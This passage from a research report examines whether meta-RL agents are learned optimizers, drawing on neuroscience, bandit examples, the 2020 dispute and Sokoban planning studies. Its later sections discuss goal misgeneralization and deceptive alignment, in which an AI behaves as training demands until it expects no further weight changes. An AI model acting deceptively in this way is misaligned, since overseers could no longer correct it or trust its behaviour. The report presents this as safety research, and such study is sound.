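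This result agrees with the prefrontal theory's claim that an experienced animal learns through activity, but it counts against the theory's optional claim that dopamine also carries reward information to the circuit. If an experienced mouse learns through activity and detects rewards by taste, a false dopamine signal should not change its next choice. If dopamine carried the reward information, as in the simulation of Stopper's rats, the false signal should have changed that choice. The two experiments used different species and tasks, so dopamine may carry this information in some settings and not in others.

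Blanco-Pozo and colleagues reproduced their data with a network in which the cortex learns to predict observations and so comes to track the hidden state of the task. Only the basal ganglia learn from reward prediction errors. This resembles VariBAD's split between a memory trained on prediction and a policy trained on reward, whereas in the 2018 theory dopamine trains the whole circuit. It is hard to distinguish these accounts in experienced mice, because in both the cortex has already learned what it needs. Wang and colleagues predicted that disturbing dopamine during early training would prevent model-based behaviour from developing. In Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' account, the cortex could still learn to track the hidden state, though the mouse might not learn what to do with it. Cortical recordings from mice whose dopamine was disturbed during early training would help decide between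 the accounts.

### Animals are not a standard of optimality

A match between a network and an animal supports the two-loop account of brains, but it is not evidence that an artificial agent's hidden state holds a Bayesian belief, because animals themselves depart from the optimal policy. In Hattori's task, a reward stayed at a port until the mouse collected it, so a neglected port became steadily more likely to hold one. When the chances of loading a reward were 0.525 and 0.175 per choice, a mouse that always licked at the better port would be rewarded on 52.5% of choices. Visiting the other port on every fifth choice would raise this to about 59%. The trained networks learned to alternate in this way, but the mice did not. Lee's mice forgot the last rule of the previous session, even though the next session began with it.

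The choices themselves also have several possible explanations. Hattori and colleagues could fit both the mice and the networks well with ordinary RL models that store a value for each side and contain no belief about the task. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* (2024) used dopamine recordings as a finer test. In a simple value learner, the prediction error for one option depends only on past results from that option, while in a learner that infers a hidden state it depends on results from both. Dopamine in the mice reflected results from both options. But a value learner that also lowers its estimate of one option whenever the other is rewarded would show the same pattern without representing any probability over hidden states.

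The networks also need far more practice than animals. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* (2024), a review, describes the implausible amount of training data that deep learning needs as a well-known weakness in modelling natural behaviour, and presents meta-learning as a remedy. Meta-learning helps networks learn new tasks after training, but the training itself remains long. Harlow's monkeys mastered the one-shot rule within about 300 pairs of objects. In the 2018 simulation, only 14 of 50 networks succeeded, and after rising above chance, these took a median of 4,875 further pairs to reach their best performance. The monkeys had an advantage, though, because they had seen objects all their lives. The networks are also trained with backpropagation, which brains are not known to use, and Hattori and colleagues say that their model is not meant to be an accurate model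 of the brain.

Comparing a network with both an exact optimum and an animal on the same task tests separately whether it is near-optimal and whether it resembles the animal's brain. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network based on the prefrontal theory to choose which computations to carry out. On simple choice tasks, it approximated the algorithms and representations of optimal models and reproduced the dynamics of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of macaques. These optimal models penalize computation, so a network can match them and still earn less reward than a Bayes-optimal policy without that penalty.

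## Whether the learned algorithm is an optimizer

A trained network can match the Bayes-optimal policy, or show activity resembling that of a monkey's neurons, without anyone knowing how it chooses actions. It might compare the likely consequences of possible actions each time, or apply a rule that training stored in its weights. AI safety researchers care about the difference because a system that searches for ways to reach a goal could competently pursue the wrong goal in situations that nobody tested.

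*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through settings of the weights and scores them by the loss. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Image classifiers generally aren't optimizers either, because they don't run a search when they label a picture, even though training optimized them.

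When training produces an optimizer, there are two optimizers, each with its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and the trained model a mesa-optimizer, which this report calls a learned optimizer. In RL², the base objective is the expected reward summed over a trial. A learned optimizer inside the network would score its options on an objective that no programmer wrote and that only has to agree with the base objective on the training tasks.

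Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioural objective" for the objective an observer can infer from a system's choices. Every system has one, even a bottle cap, whose behavioural objective is to behave like a bottle cap. So an agent whose behaviour fits an objective may not be doing any internal search.

### Three claims about an RL² agent

Arguments about RL² often run together three claims that need different evidence.

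- The agent adapts. Its behaviour improves within a trial while its weights stay fixed. Researchers can test this by withholding the reward input or erasing the memory.
- The agent runs a learning algorithm. Its hidden state changes by a rule that turns evidence about the current task into better choices across the whole family. Evidence for this comes from comparing states, as in Mikulik and colleagues' simulation test.
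- The agent searches toward a goal of its own. When it chooses, it generates several options, scores them on an objective it represents, and acts on the best. Evidence for this has to come from the computation inside the network.

A simple bandit agent can learn optimally without search. Suppose a bandit has two arms and each trial lasts 20 pulls. The agent has four counters, which record the successes and failures of each arm. It may have to choose at any of 8,855 different sets of counts. A programmer can work backwards through the Bayes-adaptive equation once, on another computer, and store the best arm for each set in a list of about 1.1 kilobytes. After every pull, the agent adds 1 to a counter, reads the entry for the new counts, and pulls that arm.

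This agent is exactly Bayes-optimal for trials of 20 pulls. It explores when that is worthwhile, stops exploring near the end, and learns about each new machine from its own wins and losses. But it never evaluates future pulls, because the programmer's computer did all the searching in advance.

An agent that looks up a Gittins index is a less clear case. It reads one number for each arm from a table and pulls the arm with the higher number. Under a strict reading, this could count as a search over two options with the index as the objective. That reading would also make almost any network that picks the highest of several outputs an optimizer, so the term would no longer be useful.

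Suppose the first agent has no list. Before each pull, it starts from its four counts, works through both arms and both outcomes for every remaining pull, and takes the arm with the higher expected total reward. This agent is an optimizer under the definition. If both agents settle ties in the same way, they make the same choice after every possible history, so an observer can't tell them apart by their choices.

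| System | Adapts | Runs a learning algorithm | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit agent with counters and a stored list | yes | yes | no |
| Bandit agent with counters that looks ahead at every pull | yes | yes | yes |
| Chess program that looks ahead with fixed rules | no | no | yes |

A small recurrent network trained on bandits probably acts more like an agent that looks up its choices in a stored list than one that plans ahead. Working backwards over 20 pulls takes 20 stages, each of which needs the result of the one before, while a single recurrent layer performs only a few operations in sequence between pulls. The network could look a pull or two ahead, or spread the work over several steps. But planning would add little, because the outer loop has already run through a great many trials and stored the results in the weights. Model-based choices on the two-step task don't settle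 whether a network plans, since a fixed rule applied to a belief produces almost the same choices.

### The dispute of 2020

In 2020, AI safety researchers argued online about whether RL² agents were learned optimizers. Matthew Botvinick, then director of neuroscience research at DeepMind and a co-author of the prefrontal theory, had described in an interview how his group found a second learning algorithm in a recurrent network, although nobody had set out to build one. He said this happens whenever a system has memory, RL trains its weights, and its tasks are related. Some researchers thought this was a clear case of learned optimization and a sign that training strongly tends to produce it.

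They point out that nobody gave the networks a learning rule, and that the rules that formed differ from the ones used to train the networks. The outer loop was model-free, but the trained networks made model-based choices and appeared to raise their learning rate when payouts became volatile. The three conditions are also common, so more capable systems will often meet them. If the human prefrontal cortex learns in the same way, as the prefrontal theory holds, then two-loop learning has already produced at least one system that plans.

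The critics agreed that the networks learn in their activations, but said that anyone who knew basic RL theory should have expected it. An agent that can't see which task it is in has to base its choices on its history, just as an agent playing Pong has to look at the ball. Successful training on bandits should therefore produce a policy that explores and then exploits. An agent with a stored list and an agent that looks ahead would both have low regret, so by Bayes' rule, observing low regret doesn't change the odds between them.

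Some critics also suggested that a simple rule could produce the published results, such as usually choosing the picture that has recently given the most reward. This could explain the one-shot choices on Wang and colleagues' version of Harlow's task, where one photograph is always rewarded, but it is less convincing for bandits. A rule that repeats an arm after a success and switches after a failure needs no hidden state, because the network receives its last action and reward as inputs. If two arms have reward probabilities drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, this rule gets about 59 rewards per 100 pulls in the long run, compared with 50 for random choice and 67 for an agent that knows the better arm. Mikulik and colleagues' bandit agents nearly matched the Bayesian agent, so they must have learned more than a rule like this.

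Part of the disagreement was over the word "search". A maze agent that enters unexplored corridors until it finds the target is searching the maze. But the definition of an optimizer requires the system to search internally among options, and a rule such as "take the nearest corridor you have not entered" doesn't involve that kind of search.

Other participants thought search was the wrong criterion. If training compiles the results of a search into fixed weights, the agent can steer towards the same outcomes as one that searches, and it would be just as worrying if those outcomes were bad. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that they only assumed search gives a system a coherent objective, and that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

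The critics were right about the narrow question, because the definition of an optimizer concerns internal structure, and the published results concerned choices, scores and fitted models of behaviour. The other side could cite Hubinger and colleagues, who themselves called this research the closest in machine learning to producing learned optimizers. But Hubinger's group based this on claims by Duan's and Wang's groups that their networks implement a learning procedure, and a network can do that without searching, as the agent with the stored list does.

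### Learning to learn from a single task

*Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (Conjecture, 2023) argues that the conditions for RL² are normal in RL training. The agent needs observations that correlate with reward, observations that correlate with its past actions, a memory that lasts, and a distribution of tasks. Most games and robot environments meet the first two conditions, because reward comes from particular situations and the agent sees what its actions do. Agents in partly hidden environments usually have a memory.

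The distribution of tasks seems to be the most restrictive condition, but Conjecture argues that most single tasks are narrow distributions, such as a maze with a random starting position. Even with a fixed start, an agent that chooses its actions at random can reach the same corridor by different routes and with different memories, and its policy has to work for all of them.

This argument makes RL² common by weakening what counts as RL². In a maze with a random start, the agent only has to find out where it is, which few people would call learning a new task. Conjecture accepts that the boundary between learning and merely adapting is blurred.

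Ortega and colleagues had already formalized this point as "spontaneous meta-learning." They consider an agent that predicts one endless stream of symbols from a single source. Both the source and the agent have a finite number of states and move between them by fixed rules. Since the stream never ends, the agent must return to at least one of its memory states, m*, infinitely often. If we cut the stream at every return to m*, the agent starts each piece in the same memory state, as if it had been reset, but the source may be in a different state each time. The source's state at the cut serves as the unknown task for the agent.

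For example, suppose the source repeats the symbols 0 0 1 0 1 1 forever, and the agent can remember only how many zeros it has seen since the last 1. Let m* be its state just after a 1. Cutting the stream after each 1 produces the pieces 001, 01 and 1, repeating in that order, but an agent in state m* can't tell which piece comes next.

| Symbols since the last 1 | Pieces still possible | Best estimate that the next symbol is 1 |
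|---|---|---|
| none | 001, 01, 1 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 001, 01 | 1/2 |
| 0 0 | 001 | 1 |

Within a piece, the agent narrows down which of the three "tasks" it is in. An agent with six memory states could track its place in the cycle and predict every symbol perfectly, so it would have nothing to learn. The tasks exist only because the agent has too little memory to do this, which is why Ortega and colleagues state the result for agents with limited capacity. An online algorithm that keeps updating such an agent on a long window of the stream is in effect training it on many pieces from different tasks, as in ordinary meta-learning.

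The proof is about the form of the training data. It does not show that the pieces have enough in common for learning within a piece to be useful, or that training will find a memory that exploits what they share. It also does not limit how long the agent takes to return to m*. A network that stores 48 numbers of 32 bits each has up to 2^1536 memory states, so in practice it may never return exactly to an earlier one. Returning to a nearby state might be enough, and Ortega and colleagues say the assumption of finitely many states can be relaxed.

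Some readers took the proof as a warning about unplanned optimizers. That reading also assumes that every learning algorithm is a form of search, and the three-entry table above is a counterexample. Ortega and colleagues are instead concerned that designers can't easily control what an agent learns to learn in this way. They describe the possible undesirable results as an open problem in AI safety.

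### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

Conjecture did not regard RL² itself as the danger. The worry was that larger RL² agents would learn to plan, and the essay offers a theoretical reason to expect this. It describes an RL² agent as trained to approximate

P(a | history) = ∫ P(a | ψ, history) · P(ψ | history) dψ,

where ψ is the unknown task and a is the optimal action. An agent could approximate this by imagining a few likely tasks, working out the best action in each, and weighing the results, which would be a kind of planning.

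But this formula describes Thompson sampling, and RL² agents can learn to behave in ways a Thompson sampler never would, such as pulling the informative arm in Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit. The Bayes-adaptive equation would support the argument better because it accounts for possible futures. Yet a network can learn the policy that solves the equation without evaluating the equation when it acts. Conjecture also acknowledges that agents might learn heuristics instead of planning, and in 2023 it called the existing evidence of learned planning weak because that evidence was only behavioural.

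Researchers have since found more direct evidence inside a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of 1.29 million weights on 900,000 levels with model-free RL and no built-in planner. This is not meta-RL, because the whole level is visible and the hidden state has no unknown task to identify. The network runs its three recurrent layers three times per move, which gives it nine sequential layers of computation before each action.

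The study defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. It found good evidence of a plan: a linear decoder could read from the hidden state which way a box would later move from each square, and it predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. When the researchers edited the hidden state so that the decoder read a different direction, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly in 49% of cases on average. In 82.5% of cases, the edit worked for at least one of the three alternative directions. The network therefore uses the plan that the decoder finds.

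They also showed the agent the same picture several times before its first move. Six of these thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. The repeated picture adds no information, so the improvement has to come from extra computation. Without these steps, the agent sometimes walks in circles early in a level without touching a box, even though every step lowers its reward by 0.1. The decoder's accuracy score rose by 0.96 points per step during the circles and by 0.60 at comparable steps elsewhere. Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. The agent seems to have learned to give up a little reward for more computing time.

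Adding pauses between pulls that bring no new evidence could show whether an RL² agent computes anything during them. The pauses would not help a bandit agent that only looks up its choices in a list. The RL² agent would need to have trained with such pauses, or they might disturb its memory.

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the Sokoban network does not search. They found no sign that it holds several plans at once or represents each plan's value. The thinking time each level needed also didn't match the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm.

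Later work on the network's weights makes the algorithm look more like a search. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the 96 channels of the hidden state, each a grid the shape of the board. They classed 59 as path channels, most of which are active at a square if a box or the player will leave it in a particular direction. When they erased what these channels carried over from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference.

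The weights between the path channels extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and remove its last moves, so that another route can take over. When paths conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the others. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards, but Taufeeque and colleagues used this understanding to make it solve a 40 × 40 level by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4, which kept longer paths stable.

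The network thus builds partial plans, abandons routes that fail and lets conflicting ones compete. This meets most of the definition of an optimizer, but the objective is less clear. Activation strength determines which path wins, and neither study shows that this strength represents expected reward. The network represents the targets, and paths grow backwards from them, so a reader could reasonably call the targets its goal. A stricter reader would want evidence that the network scores each plan.

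The Sokoban results are good evidence that model-free training can produce planning in hidden state, but weaker evidence that RL² agents plan, because both the network and the game favour planning. The network's layers have the same shape as the board and run several times per move. Mistakes in Sokoban can also be permanent, while a bandit agent can recover from a bad pull.

### What the inner loop pursues

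An agent with no internal search has no inner objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, but its learning can still steer it towards particular outcomes. An RL² network receives reward as an input, so the inner loop may learn to favour whatever raises that input. It may also learn to favour something that merely accompanied reward during training.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with a maze agent that is rewarded for reaching a door. If all the doors in training are red, an agent that heads for red things does as well as one that heads for doors. If the doors are then blue and other objects are red, the agent that heads for red things will still find its way through the maze, but to the wrong objects. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent's abilities carry over to a new situation but its apparent goal does not.

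The red doors are a thought experiment, but Kirsch and colleagues documented a case in an agent with memory, using a grid world of hearts and traps. After hearts began to give −1 instead of 1, the RL² agent could still find them and went on collecting them. This is more striking than it would be in an agent without memory, because the network received the −1 as an input after each heart and could have changed its behaviour.

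Bandit agents depend much more on the reward input, and Wang and colleagues' agents performed at chance without it. In the later simulation of the rat experiment, the network's preferences followed the reward input even when it was falsified, so its inner loop was learning from that input rather than from the rewards the arms actually delivered.

The training tasks can explain both results. On a bandit, the reward is the only clue to which arm is good. In the grid world, the agent could see whether an object was a heart, and hearts were always good, so the reward input added nothing. Even a Bayes-optimal agent for those tasks would ignore it. If hearts had been bad in 1% of the training tasks, the Bayes-optimal agent would still approach the first one, which would be worth 0.98 on average. But a single reward of −1 would prove that hearts were bad in this task, and the agent would avoid them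 from then on. Ordinary training might not find this policy, because in 99% of trials it earns no more than a policy that always collects hearts.

The agent's behavioural objective can reasonably be described as "collect hearts", but its behaviour doesn't show that the network represents such an objective. A planner that values hearts would behave this way, and so would an agent following a rule to move towards the nearest heart. Putting a heart behind an unfamiliar kind of wall might distinguish them, since a planner could work out a detour and an agent following the rule could get stuck.

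The outer loop uses an actor-critic agent's value estimate for training, although the estimate may look like a represented objective because it predicts future reward. The agent chooses its actions from a separate output, so in the standard design, removing the value output after training would not change its choices.

Hubinger and colleagues also discuss a learned optimizer whose goal extends beyond the current round of training. If it understood that training was selecting it for a different objective, it might behave as that objective required until it expected no further changes to its weights. They call this deceptive alignment and describe their analysis as speculative. Standard RL² training gives an agent little reason to develop such a goal, because the memory resets after each trial and actions get no credit for rewards in later trials. Memory that lasts across weight updates would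 remove one of these barriers. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an optimizer with such a memory could learn which behavior training rewards before training corrects its goal.

### Testing an agent with frozen weights

Freezing a model's weights normally means that people will use the version that was tested, but an RL² agent's weights fix only how it responds to its history. Its behaviour at the thousandth step also depends on the previous 999 steps, which may be unlike anything seen in testing.

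Hubinger and colleagues count running a system for longer, or giving it more memories, as a change in the distribution it faces, so the length of a test matters. A test no longer than the training trials would not have shown the drop in RL²'s return on Zintgraf and colleagues' hidden-goal grid.

Testing an agent on every history is impractical even for small problems. In a two-armed bandit with 20 pulls, the agent may have to choose after any of about 367 billion histories, but these produce only 8,855 sets of win and loss counts for the two arms. If the agent's choices were shown to depend only on these counts, testing one history for each set would be enough. However, trained networks often remember more than the counts, so two histories with the same counts may lead to different choices.

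An agent that learns from its inputs can learn from false ones. Suppose an agent with frozen weights estimates payouts by counting, and arm B pays 20% of the time. Someone falsifies B's first five results to look like successes. The agent then estimates B's payout probability at 6/7, and it needs about nine more pulls of B with accurate results before that estimate is likely to fall below 1/2, its estimate for an untried arm. Inspecting the weights would not reveal the tampering, because they never changed.

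The same weights and current input can produce different actions depending on the hidden state, so testers should record that state, or the context if the agent is a transformer, along with the agent's actions. Otherwise they can't reproduce a failure. Some tests should start the agent with memories from another task, as happened when OpenAI researchers changed the physics partway through a robot hand's trial. Reversing the rewards during a trial would show whether the agent follows the reward or a proxy for it. In deployment, resetting the hidden state returns the agent to how it was at the start of a trial, but it also erases everything the agent has learned about its current task.
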